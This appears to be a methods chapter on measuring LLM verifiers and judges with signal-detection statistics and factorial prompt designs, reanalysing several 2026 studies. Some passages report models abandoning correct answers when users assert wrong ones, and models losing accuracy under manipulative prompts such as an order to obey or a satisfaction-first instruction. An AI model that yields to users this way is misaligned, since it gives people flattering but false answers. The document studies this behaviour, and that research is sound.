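*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on reviewing restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Some recommendations were correct. The others broke exactly one criterion, and the evidence for these always included a customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied the account of how the recommendation had supposedly been checked, from no account to a long one stating that every criterion had been verified.

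A long account made some of the reviewing models more suspicious. In the most affected model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while the two Claude models hardly changed. The five models together caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations whatever the account, so Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to a shifted threshold for rejection. This is plausible, but the errors were too easy to catch for the result to prove it. When the share of faulty recommendations caught is already close to 100%, it has almost no room to rise, so a lower threshold for rejection looks much the same as a reduced ability to tell correct recommendations from faulty ones.

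A related problem arises in tests with few borderline cases, where a shift in the threshold changes few verdicts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale, and all had accuracy between 92.7% and 98.3%. But the study's measure of leniency fell from 81.3% with the basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. On ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

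A model can also prefer one of the answer words. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked open models whether an action was wise, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Most said "yes" less often than they should have. The researchers then reversed the question, asking, for example, whether using the tool was a mistake. A model that needs strong evidence before it recommends an action should still recommend it too rarely when "no" means "go ahead", whereas a model that just prefers the word "no" should recommend it too often. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had a strong preference for "no" and an almost neutral threshold for recommending an action. The other twelve still had a high threshold after the researchers allowed for the word preference.

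The finance department can do the same check by asking "Does the claim comply?" in one run and "Does the claim break the policy?" in another. If the model answers "no" too often in both runs, it will seem too strict with the first question and too lenient with the second.

### Seven prompts, recalculated

Min and colleagues published two error rates, under-closure and over-closure, for each model and prompt in CROWN-QA, their test of whether a missing fact justifies a "no". They did not calculate $d'$ or $c$, so the values below come from putting their rates into the formulas, with "no" in place of "reject". $H$ is the share of justified "no" answers that the model gives, which is one minus under-closure, and $F$ is over-closure. A positive $c$ means the model is reluctant to say "no".

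Each cell gives $d'$ followed by $c$.

| Prompt | Qwen | Haiku | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 1.11 / −0.23 | 1.42 / −0.48 | 1.66 / −1.54 |
| Rule | 1.73 / −0.25 | 1.97 / 0.13 | 1.74 / −0.74 |
| Rule, reason step by step | 2.29 / −0.56 | 2.57 / −0.13 | 2.34 / −0.49 |
| Rule, answer "unknown" if unsure | 1.63 / 0.31 | 1.95 / 0.19 | 1.99 / −0.50 |
| Rule, then review the first answer | 1.55 / 0.58 | 2.09 / −0.08 | 2.01 / −1.05 |
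| Form | 1.91 / −0.13 | 2.34 / −0.06 | 1.93 / −1.11 |
| Form, reason step by step | 2.44 / −0.53 | 2.44 / −0.29 | 2.39 / −0.95 |

For Qwen, the instruction to answer "unknown" if unsure moved $c$ from −0.25 to 0.31, while $d'$ went from 1.73 to 1.63. With 2,500 questions of each kind, each $d'$ value has a sampling margin of about ±0.08, so the small fall could be chance, but the shift in $c$ is too large to be. The instruction made Qwen more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

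For Haiku, stating the rule raised $d'$ from 1.42 to 1.97, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 2.57. Adding reasoning lowered both error rates, which a shifted threshold can't explain. Reasoning raised $d'$ in all six comparisons in the table, although the gain for Haiku with the form was only 0.10. With both the rule and the form, reasoning also moved Qwen's and Haiku's thresholds toward "no" and Gemma's toward "yes".

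The same sentence can affect each model differently. The rule improved Qwen's discrimination without changing its threshold. With Gemma, it raised balanced accuracy by 13.5 points, from 61.5% to 75.0%, but $d'$ rose by only 0.08. Gemma had answered "no" to almost everything without the rule, and the rule mostly made it answer "yes" more often. When Gemma then reviewed its first answers, its $d'$ rose, but its balanced accuracy fell by about two points because the review moved its threshold back toward "no".

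A model's $d'$ for a whole test can be high even if it has not improved on one group of items. Haiku's 2.57 combines questions that state the source's coverage with questions that only imply it. For the pairs that only imply it, such as the master index and the highlights digest, Haiku's $d'$ was 0.65 with the bare question and 0.70 with the rule and reasoning. With 312 such pairs, that difference is far too small to count as a gain.

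### When the two spreads differ

These values rely on the equal-variance assumption, which often fails. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 airport screeners looked for weapons and other prohibited items, first deciding as they normally would and then with instructions to flag bags more readily. $d'$ fell under the second instruction. Anyone who assumed equal variance would have wrongly concluded that the instruction made screeners worse at recognising prohibited items.

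The more likely explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so the evidence from bags that contain one is more spread out than the evidence from harmless bags. If $s$ is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with a prohibited item, a better measure is

$$d_a=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big[z(H)-s\,z(F)\big],$$

which equals $d'$ when $s=1$. With $s=0.6$, a value suggested by earlier studies, $d_a$ stayed the same under both instructions.

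Language models can have unequal spreads too. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability a model assigned to its own answer as the evidence that the answer was right. The estimated ratio was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52. The task was question answering, not verification, so the figure can't be carried over to CROWN-QA. The ratio there may exceed 1, because the questions whose correct answer is "unknown" include both partial sources and complete sources with the wrong scope.

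We therefore repeated the calculation with two different ratios, $s=0.6$ and its inverse, 1.67. For Haiku, the three prompts give a $d_a$ of 1.61, 1.85 and 2.56 with the first ratio, and 1.14, 1.97 and 2.43 with the second, so the improvement doesn't depend on which one we assume. For Qwen, the instruction to answer "unknown" if unsure lowers $d_a$ from 1.80 to 1.43 with the first ratio and raises it from 1.56 to 1.73 with the second. Qwen certainly shifted toward "unknown", but we can't establish from the rates alone that its discrimination stayed the same.

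One pair of rates per prompt is not enough to determine the ratio. Joining the points from several prompts into a curve doesn't help, because that assumes the prompts changed only the threshold, which is what the test is meant to establish. It is better to get a probability or a confidence rating with every verdict. Each confidence level can then serve as a threshold, so each prompt gets its own ROC curve. Phalod's comparison of two wordings used AUROC, the area under such a curve, which doesn't require assuming normal distributions.

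### Two procedures that get the same score

Liu and colleagues used ROC curves to argue that models differ more in strictness than in ability. They began with a flaw in the usual tests of claim-checking, which mostly create false claims by changing one prominent detail, such as a number, a label or the direction of a trend. A verifier that checks only the most prominent part of a claim will reject these false claims and accept the true ones, and so will a verifier that checks every part. Scores on such tests therefore cannot show which procedure a model uses.

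To tell the procedures apart, the researchers used the false claims mentioned earlier, whose most prominent part was true. They had GPT-5-mini list five facts from a source, then write three statements that each combined some of these facts, then draw three conclusions from the statements. The model altered one statement or conclusion, left the facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim from the altered version. One of the researchers reviewed the 685 results and kept 583.

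One source describes a breast cancer trial that admitted only Japanese women with an untreated tumour larger than 2 cm. The new false claim gets the disease and the tumour size right but says that women can take part "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A single line of the entry rules contradicts this. The example therefore tests whether a verifier reads past the prominent part, although the researchers intended it to test whether a verifier can combine several facts.

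Eight models judged ordinary and new false claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. The table shows how many percentage points the share of false claims rejected fell when the new claims replaced the ordinary ones.

| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 |
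| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

The paper's text gives a range of 3.0 to 12.7 points for clinical trials, which doesn't match its table. Each rate comes from about 200 claims, so any one of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but all 24 differences are in the same direction.

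The new claims were longer than the ordinary ones, but length doesn't seem to have caused the drop. When the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each collection in a longer, more formal style, models rejected them about as often as before. Models were also more likely to accept *true* claims that combined several facts than ordinary true claims. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general tendency to accept this kind of claim, in addition to overlooking the errors in it.

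In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the list of facts along with the source. This did not consistently help, so finding the facts was probably not the main difficulty. Adding the statements that combined the facts did help. Adding the conclusions too brought the models close to a perfect score on clinical trials and tables, but the prompt then contained the true conclusion that the false claim had distorted. On charts, adding the conclusions only returned the models to their starting score.

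### Five prompts on one curve

Gemini 3.0 Flash had some of the largest drops and Claude Sonnet 4.5 some of the smallest. To find out whether Claude was better at checking or only stricter, Liu and colleagues ran Gemini with five prompts. From the most lenient to the strictest in effect, they were:

1. Split the claim into parts and reject it only if the evidence contradicts one of them.
2. Do not reject a claim only because evidence is missing.
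3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim (the original prompt).
4. Accept the claim only if the evidence explicitly supports all of it.
5. Split the claim into parts and accept it only if the evidence fully supports each one.

The five prompts state different acceptance rules, but the correct verdicts are the same under all of them, because the evidence supports the true claims and contradicts the false ones.

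Gemini's five results fell along a smooth ROC curve. The stricter prompts caught more of the new false claims but also rejected more of the true ones. Claude's single result, under the original prompt, lay on the same curve near Gemini's strict end. The researchers concluded that the gap between model families reflects different thresholds and strategies rather than different reasoning ability, and that prompting can't overcome the underlying weakness.

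The published rates support the first conclusion for this pair of models. On charts, Gemini rejected 60.6% of the new false claims and accepted 75.6% of the true ones, while Claude rejected 83.1% and accepted 52.6%. The two rates average 68% for each model, so Claude's much smaller drop is not evidence that it checks claims better.

It doesn't hold for models in general. The next table gives $d'$ for four of the eight models, calculated from the published rates for the new false claims and the ordinary true ones.

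| Model | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.06 | 2.03 | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.02 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.73 | 1.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Each value has a margin of about 0.3 either way. Gemini and Claude are close on all three collections, but the margins are wide enough that they could differ moderately. GPT-4o-mini has a far lower value on all three, and no threshold would make it match the others. GPT-5.4 has the highest value on all three, but its lead over Claude could be due to chance.

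The curve is also weak evidence because only Gemini's prompt varied. Claude was run with one prompt, which gives only one point, and two different curves can cross at one point. If Claude had also been run with all five prompts, the researchers could have compared the models at several levels of strictness.

Liu and colleagues also offer two explanations for Claude's smaller drops. Safety training may have made Claude quick to reject, which would be a difference in threshold rather than in checking. Or Claude may check claims more thoroughly. A judge model that scored the written reasoning on clinical claims gave Claude 89.2 out of 100 for thoroughness on the new claims and Gemini 84.9. Neither explanation is well supported, since no experiment varied the safety training, and the judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of one human annotator.

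Tests of five prompts on one model, Gemini, don't establish that prompting can't overcome the weakness. Four of the prompts mainly varied how much support a claim needs, so it isn't surprising that they moved the threshold. In CROWN-QA, a general instruction to reason step by step improved discrimination in all three models. The Gemini tests do show that splitting a claim into parts and requiring support for each, a popular method for careful verification, was not enough for that model.

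### How the share of faulty items changes the score

A test can also hide a bad threshold if most of its items are faulty. If a share $\pi$ of the items is faulty, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi H+(1-\pi)(1-F).$$

This is why the checklist that Opus wrote for Asgari and colleagues, which fails nearly every security report, scores 89% if 90% of the reports are flawed and 52% if half are. Their hand-written checklist caught 83.3% of flawed reports and passed 97.2% of correct ones, so it was far more useful. But on the set with 90% flawed reports, it would score only 85%. The ranking flips when about 86% of the reports are flawed. (The paper says 80%, but its own rates give the higher figure.)

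Like these researchers, people often build test sets for verifiers by planting several errors in each correct example, so most items are faulty. A prompt tuned for accuracy on such a set tends to be too strict for ordinary work.

A verifier with a bad threshold also makes other systems hard to compare. Collot and colleagues show that if two systems differ by $\Delta x$ in their true share of faulty outputs, the verifier will on average measure a difference of only $(H-F)\,\Delta x$. Suppose 10% of one agent's security reports are flawed and 50% of another's. The model-written checklist has $H=98.6\%$ and $F=94.4\%$, so it would fail about 94.8% of the first agent's reports and 96.5% of the second's, a difference of less than 2 points when the true difference is 40.

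The right threshold depends on the share of faulty items and on what each kind of error costs. Under the equal-variance assumption, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of rejecting a good claim}}{\text{cost of accepting a bad one}}\right).$$

In the finance department's test, 80% of the claims were bad. If both errors are equally harmful, the best criterion for that set is −0.73. The verifier's was −0.70, so its 88% accuracy was about as high as its discrimination allowed. If only 20% of next month's claims are bad, the same verifier will get 67% right. Moving the criterion to 0.73 would restore 88% accuracy without improving its ability to tell good claims from bad. If accepting a bad claim is five times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best criterion for next month is −0.12, close to neutral.

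An instruction such as "answer 'unknown' if unsure" is a clumsy way to make this adjustment, because nobody knows beforehand how much it will change a given model's answers. If the model returns a probability that the claim is bad, the department can keep the same prompt and use old claims with known verdicts to choose the cut-off.

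## Crossing prompt features in one experiment

Suppose the finance department starts again with a bare prompt that only asks whether a claim complies. It then writes a second prompt that adds a checklist and a statement about how to treat missing documents. On a set with equal numbers of good and bad claims, Model A gets 62% of the verdicts right with the bare prompt and 84% with the new one. The department has good reason to switch, but it doesn't know why the new prompt works better. All 22 points might come from the statement, or all from the checklist, or the two might help only in combination.

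Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives a chemical example of this problem. An experimenter makes two runs at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200 degrees with 1.5%. If the yield differs, either the temperature or the catalyst could be responsible, and more runs with the same two settings will not show which. Some of the prompt comparisons described earlier have this weakness, including the one with Aggarwal and Hu's one-paragraph prompt.

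### Two factors, four prompts

A *factor* is a feature that the experimenter varies on purpose, and its *levels* are the settings it can take. The department has two factors, the completeness statement and the checklist, and each has two levels, absent and present. A *prompt-factorial design* tests combinations of these levels on the same items and models. The department therefore needs two more prompts, one with only the statement and one with only the checklist. It also tries a second model. These are fictitious results:

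| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62% | 72% | B by 10 |
| Statement only | 80% | 76% | A by 4 |
| Checklist only | 70% | 74% | B by 4 |
| Both | 84% | 78% | A by 6 |
| Mean | 74% | 75% | B by 1 |

The *main effect* of a factor is the change in the score when the factor goes from absent to present, averaged over the levels of the other factor. For the statement, it is

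$$
\text{A: }\frac{(80-62)+(84-70)}{2}=16,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{(76-72)+(78-74)}{2}=4.
$$

The same calculation gives the checklist a main effect of 6 points for Model A and 2 for Model B.

Two factors *interact* if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The statement adds 18 points to Model A's score without the checklist and 14 with it, an interaction of −4 points. For Model B it adds 4 points either way, so there is no interaction.

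The model can count as a third factor. On average, the statement helps A by 12 points more than it helps B, and this model-by-prompt interaction is large enough to reverse the ranking. B leads without the statement and A leads with it, and adding the checklist changes only the size of the lead. An evaluator who tried only the bare prompt would have reported a clear win for B, while one who tried only the full prompt would have reported a clear win for A.

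Measuring the combined effect of two features requires a fourth prompt that contains both. Adding one feature at a time to the bare prompt takes only three prompts, and for Model A it gives gains of 18 and 8 points. Adding both gains to the bare prompt's score gives 88%, but Model A scores 84% when the prompt has both features.

The three-prompt experiment also uses its data less efficiently. Each of its effects comes from two scores, while each main effect in the factorial design comes from all four. If the errors in the scores are independent and equally large, the three-prompt estimate has twice the variance of the factorial one. The interaction, which is the difference between the statement's two effects, has twice the standard error of the statement's main effect, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many verdicts.

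### A model for single verdicts

These averages don't take account of the fact that some claims are harder than others, or that the department could have phrased the statement differently. A *mixed-effects logistic model* includes both. It describes the chance that a single verdict is right. Let $m$ be 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B, and let $s$ and $c$ be 1 if the prompt contains the statement and the checklist. For item $i$ and phrasing $p$,

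$$
\begin{aligned}
\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}={}&\beta_0+\beta_M m+\beta_S s+\beta_C c+\beta_{MS}\,ms+\beta_{MC}\,mc+\beta_{SC}\,sc+\beta_{MSC}\,msc\\
&+u_i+u_{im}+w_p+w_{pm}+e_{imp}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is the *log-odds*. An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.39. The first line on the right contains the *fixed effects*, each a single number. The second contains the *random effects*, which vary by item or phrasing. The software estimates how much they vary.

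| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Model B with the bare prompt | 0.94 |
| $\beta_M$ | How far A differs from B with the bare prompt | −0.45 |
| $\beta_S$, $\beta_C$ | Effect on B of the statement alone and the checklist alone | 0.21, 0.10 |
| $\beta_{MS}$, $\beta_{MC}$ | How much more each of them alone helps A | 0.69, 0.26 |
| $\beta_{SC}$ | Interaction between statement and checklist for B | 0.01 |
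| $\beta_{MSC}$ | How far that interaction differs for A | −0.10 |
| $u_i$, $u_{im}$ | Item $i$ is easier or harder for both models, or for one of them | |
| $w_p$, $w_{pm}$ | Phrasing $p$ works better or worse for both models, or for one | |
| $e_{imp}$ | One item goes unusually well or badly with one phrasing and model | |

The values come directly from the eight scores and leave out the random effects. A fitted model would usually give values somewhat further from zero. $\beta_{MS}$ is the most important value for comparing Model A with Model B. The statement alone multiplies Model A's odds of a right verdict by 2.45 and Model B's by 1.23, a ratio of about 2, whose natural logarithm is 0.69.

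With absent coded as 0, $\beta_M$ is the gap under the bare prompt only, so it would be a mistake to read it as the difference in ability. If the analyst instead codes absent as −1 and present as +1, the corresponding term reflects the average gap over the four prompts, which is close to zero here. The data and the fitted probabilities are the same under both codings.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses a similar statistical model for numerical scores. It treats items and prompts as random because evaluators want to generalize to others they might have drawn, and language models as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately. Random effects mattered in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which fitted a logistic model to right and wrong answers from people and language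 models. Removing the random effect for either items or participants made the fit significantly worse.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. Adding Model A's separate gains in percentage points predicts 88% with both features, but adding them in log-odds predicts 85%, close to the actual 84%. Most of the four-point interaction therefore arises because percentage points are harder to gain closer to 100%. The reversal of the ranking doesn't depend on the scale, because the model with the higher percentage also has the higher log-odds.

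### Keeping the comparison fair

The completeness statement needs particular care because it can change the correct verdict. If the statement is "this file is complete" and some of the files are not, the answer key has to contradict either the prompt or the facts. The department can avoid this by preparing a complete and a partial version of each file, with a cover sheet identifying which is which. The statement then explains that a document missing from a complete file doesn't exist, while one missing from a partial file may exist elsewhere. The correct verdict depends on the file and stays the same whether or not the prompt contains the statement.

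The experiment needs both complete and partial files. Suppose the statement raises accuracy on claims with a missing approval from 60% to 90% when the file is complete, but lowers it from 80% to 50% when the file is partial. A test with only complete files would show a gain of 30 points. With equal numbers of both, accuracy would stay at 70%, because the statement only makes the model more likely to conclude that a missing approval doesn't exist.

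The department should also write several phrasings of the statement and the checklist. With only one phrasing of each, it can't tell the effect of including a completeness statement from the effect of that statement's wording.

Both additions make the prompt longer, and length itself may have an effect. A control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length can help separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Irrelevant text may distract a model more than useful text does, so the department should also keep the short prompt in the experiment.

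Repeating identical prompts shows how much results vary by chance between runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) ran 48 prompts on 40 items with two judge models, four times each and at two temperatures. Without such repeats, $e_{imp}$ in the model above is hard to tell from chance variation.

An analysis of accuracy alone can miss a change in strictness. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* crossed three prompts, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models, and found a fall of 28.9 points in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that were false acceptances. The judges made only about 21 errors each on 600 answers, so the fall amounts to roughly six answers per judge. The reported accuracy may also be too high. The study took the judges' majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed, so a mistake that nearly all of them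 shared would count as a right answer.

The department could estimate both error rates in one regression that predicts whether a claim is rejected and includes a factor for whether the claim is actually bad. If the regression uses the $z$ from signal detection instead of log-odds, the coefficient of this factor is $d'$ under the bare prompt. Its interaction with the completeness statement is the change in $d'$, so a statement that only made the language model stricter would leave this interaction at zero.

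Finally, the department should decide on its analysis before it sees the results. Eight factors form 28 pairs, and even if none of the pairs interacts, testing them all at a 5% significance threshold will produce 1.4 false positives on average. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, sets a good example. Its plan predicted that interactions between pairs of factors would explain at least 20% of the variation in how faithful the answers were to the documents. The study reports that they did not, and that it ran only 167 of the 242 planned configurations.

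### A request to verify

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, used a factorial design to study how easily models give up a right answer. Seven small open models answered four-option questions in six African languages. Whenever a model answered correctly, it received a follow-up in English that named one of the wrong options. The follow-up presented this option either as a possibility ("Candidate answer: …") or as correct ("Correct answer: …"), and either did or did not ask the model to verify the question independently. The table shows how often the models chose the suggested wrong option.

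| Wrong option presented as | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A possibility | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| The correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Assertive wording raised the share of wrong choices by 20.5 points without a request to verify and by 40.2 points with one, an interaction of 19.7 points. (The published effects come from unrounded rates.) Assertive wording also multiplied the odds of a wrong choice by about 2.5 without the request and 5.5 with it, so the interaction isn't just a result of measuring in percentage points.

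On average, asking the models to verify reduced wrong choices by 27 points when the user offered a possibility, but by only 8 when the user made an assertion, which is when a user would most need the help. Awuni and colleagues describe this 19.7-point difference as the request increasing the models' sensitivity to assertion. That is correct, but it could give the impression that the request makes matters worse.

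The researchers wrote three versions of each follow-up. The main effect of assertive wording was 42.5 points in the first version, 28.5 in the second and 20.1 in the third. The interaction varied less, from 16.5 to 22.7 points. If the researchers had used only the first version, they would have reported a main effect about twice as large as with only the third. The main effect also varied by model, from 9.2 points for Afrique-Llama-8B to 47.0 for Qwen3-8B.

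Many of the correct answers that the models abandoned were probably guesses, since the models initially answered only 34% of the questions correctly and random guessing would get 25%. But lucky guesses don't explain the effect of assertive wording, which was slightly larger (34.8 points instead of 30.4) when the researchers reordered the options and kept only the cases in which the model was right again. The experiment measured whether models stick to an answer, though, not how well they check an object against criteria.

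### Instructions and examples that overlap

In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) started with instructions written for human annotators and varied how much of them the models received. The models annotated messages that people had sent during economics experiments. In one task, they decided whether a message contained a promise. In the other two, one for a voting game and one for coordination games, they rated how many steps of strategic reasoning a message showed.

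The table gives GPT-5.4's agreement with the human annotators. The full instructions define each category in detail and explain the game. For the strategy tasks, they also explain the theory.

| Task | One-line instructions | One line and examples | Full instructions | Full instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Strategy, voting game | 47.4% | 84.8% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
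| Strategy, coordination games | 49.6% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

In the voting game, worked examples added 37.4 points with the one-line instructions but only 2.6 with the full ones. An evaluator who had tested the examples with only one of these prompts would have concluded either that they help a lot or that they barely help. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute this difference to overlap between examples and definitions, which convey much of the same information, so a model gains little from having both. For promises, however, the benefit of examples hardly depended on the instructions, at 16.6 points with the one-line version and 14.0 with the full one.

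The instructions also changed the ranking of models. With one-line instructions for the coordination games, the small GPT-5.4 nano agreed with the annotators on 53.1% of messages and the much larger Qwen 3.5 397B on 43.6%. With full instructions, Qwen led 74.6% to 68.9%. Chance would not easily produce either gap with 851 messages.

The experiment also controlled for length. One condition expanded the full instructions with relevant explanations, and another added irrelevant text of the same length. Neither made a significant difference to GPT-5.4. Both affected the smaller models when the prompt contained no examples, so without the irrelevant text for comparison, readers might have attributed the whole effect to the explanations, when part of it comes from length.

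Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that if a prompt gives the same results in different formats and wordings, it probably contains all the information the model needs. Their results on promises are a counterexample. Changing the format of the full instructions made almost no difference to GPT-5.4, but adding examples raised its agreement by 14 points.

The tests included only messages on which two human annotators had agreed, which leaves out the most ambiguous ones. (The paper also says that the four models reached 82% to 88% agreement with the complete instructions and examples. Its own table gives this range only for GPT-5.4, while the smallest model reached 68% to 83%.)

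### The same sentence with opposite effects

An, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these crossed designs in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*. They tested how manipulative prompts affect answers to about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. One factor was the standing instruction, which told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were sentences that the user's message could contain: an order to obey, an insult, a promise of approval, and a demand to treat the user's view of reality as true. Each factor had two levels, which gave $2\times2^4=32$ prompts, and they ran all of them on six models.

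They then fitted a logistic model for each language model. Because they coded absent as −1 and present as +1, adding a sentence changes the log-odds by twice its coefficient. The coefficient for the order to obey was +0.170 for Qwen3-Max and −0.411 for the small Qwen3-8B, so adding the order multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.40 for Qwen3-Max and by 0.44 for Qwen3-8B. If both had been right 80% of the time without the order, it would have raised Qwen3-Max to 85% and lowered Qwen3-8B to 64%. Averaging over the two models would have hidden the increase for Qwen3-Max.

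The instruction to put satisfaction first lowered accuracy in all six models. The demand to accept the user's reality lowered it sharply in GPT-5 and clearly in the three open Qwen models, but had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen3-Max.

An and colleagues used one sentence for each kind of manipulation, so their result for "orders" is a result for the sentence beginning "You must follow my instructions exactly". Every added sentence also lengthened the prompt, and they didn't test neutral text for comparison. They counted a reply without a valid option as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may come from objections or questions rather than false answers. The 32 prompts are enough to estimate how the manipulations interact with each other, but the fitted model includes only their interactions with the standing instruction, so it can't show whether an insult has a different effect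 when it accompanies an order.

Some evidence suggests that prompts affect weaker models more in verification too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared a default prompt with a strict and a flexible one and found larger changes in weaker models. But the strict prompt required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely, while the flexible one accepted equivalent wording, so some of the changed verdicts could be correct.

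### Testing only a fraction of the combinations

Each two-level factor doubles the number of prompts, so the eight choices in the original expense prompt already gave 256. A *fractional factorial design* tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that the main effects can still be estimated.

Suppose the department wants to test four features: the statement, the checklist, room for reasoning and an answer form. There are 16 combinations. Purdue University's *2k−p Factorial Design* (2006), a set of lecture notes, explains how to choose eight of them. The experimenter writes down all eight combinations of the first three features, then derives the fourth from them. If $x_1,\dots,x_4$ are −1 for absent and +1 for present, one such rule is

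$$x_4=x_1x_2x_3.$$

This selects the eight prompts that contain none, two or all four of the features. Each feature is present in four of the eight, and for any two features, each of the four combinations of present and absent occurs in two prompts.

Leaving out half of the combinations causes *aliasing*, where two or more effects produce exactly the same pattern in the data. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a fraction of this kind in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to test four aids for an AI agent that writes input files for simulation software: a document search, a check that blocks the agent from finishing with invalid files, a validator that the agent can call, and a cheat sheet.

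The four combinations with both the search and the blocking check, or with neither, had an average quality score of 0.893, and the other four averaged 0.904. The difference could come from the search and the check interfering with each other, but it could just as well come from an interaction between the validator and the cheat sheet, because the first four combinations are also exactly the ones with both or neither of those. It is also small enough to be noise. Ho and colleagues chose a factorial design partly because adding one aid at a time could miss an interaction between the search and the check, but the fraction of combinations they tested can't isolate that interaction either.

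They also added a ninth combination, the check, validator and cheat sheet without the search, which they describe as the best according to the main effects. But the check's main effect was −0.008, so by the main effects the best combination is the validator and cheat sheet alone. The fraction already contained that pair, which scored 0.921, compared with 0.911 for the added combination, but this difference is also within the noise.

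Testing a larger fraction of the combinations reduces aliasing. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five changes to the training of small language models using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. In this design, main effects and two-way interactions no longer alias each other, but they still alias interactions among three or more factors. The paper notes that a small measured effect could therefore be two large effects with opposite signs that nearly cancel.

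Smaller fractions make the problem worse, because testing $1/2^p$ of the combinations generally aliases each effect with $2^p-1$ others. If the department tested only 16 of its 256 prompts, each main effect would be aliased with 15 other effects. The estimate would be trustworthy only if those effects were negligible, and data from the 16 prompts alone can't show whether they are.

Fractions are also less useful in prompt experiments than in most others. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) cites a result that a fraction and a full design with the same total number of tests are equally precise if the effects are the same for every item. A fraction has fewer combinations and more tests of each, which helps a lot when every combination requires a new training run. But a program can assemble all 256 prompts from the same parts, and the department could spread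 the same number of tests over all of them by using only some prompts for each claim. A fraction is still useful if people have to read every prompt to check that the answer key applies.

*TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) builds prompts from 15 short instructions for solving school mathematics problems, such as "Think through this step by step." Each prompt contains exactly three instructions, which allows 455 combinations, and each design it compares tests only 21 of them. Each pair of instructions appears together in an average of 0.6 prompts, which is too few to estimate the 105 two-way interactions, so the analysis assumes that they are negligible.

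The experiment was good at finding harmful instructions but had more trouble finding helpful ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, several designs identified setting up equations and arranging the data in a table as harmful. On new problems, prompts with the three lowest-ranked instructions reduced accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points for eight of the nine designs. Prompts with the three highest-ranked instructions raised accuracy by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and a random choice of 21 prompts did about as well.

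One reason is that the model already solved 83% of the problems without any of the instructions. Every prompt contained exactly three instructions, so including one meant leaving out another. An instruction could therefore rank high because it did less harm than the others, even if it was no better than no instruction. This weakness became visible because Xie and colleagues compared their final prompts with an empty one.

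### What the average covers

In the department's experiment, Model B averages 75% and Model A 74% when all four prompts are weighted equally. That weighting is a choice. If nine out of ten prompts in real use contained the completeness statement, and half of the prompts with the statement and half of those without it had a checklist, A would average 80.4% and B 76.6%. If no prompt contained the statement and half had a checklist, B would lead by 73% to 66%.

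The experiment also provides no information about features that it kept constant. If all four prompts demand an immediate verdict, A and B might swap ranks again when allowed to reason first, and no statistical model can determine this from the existing data. Even for a feature that did vary, the estimate applies only to the levels tested, so results from a checklist with three sensible checks don't apply to one with twelve checks that reject every good claim.

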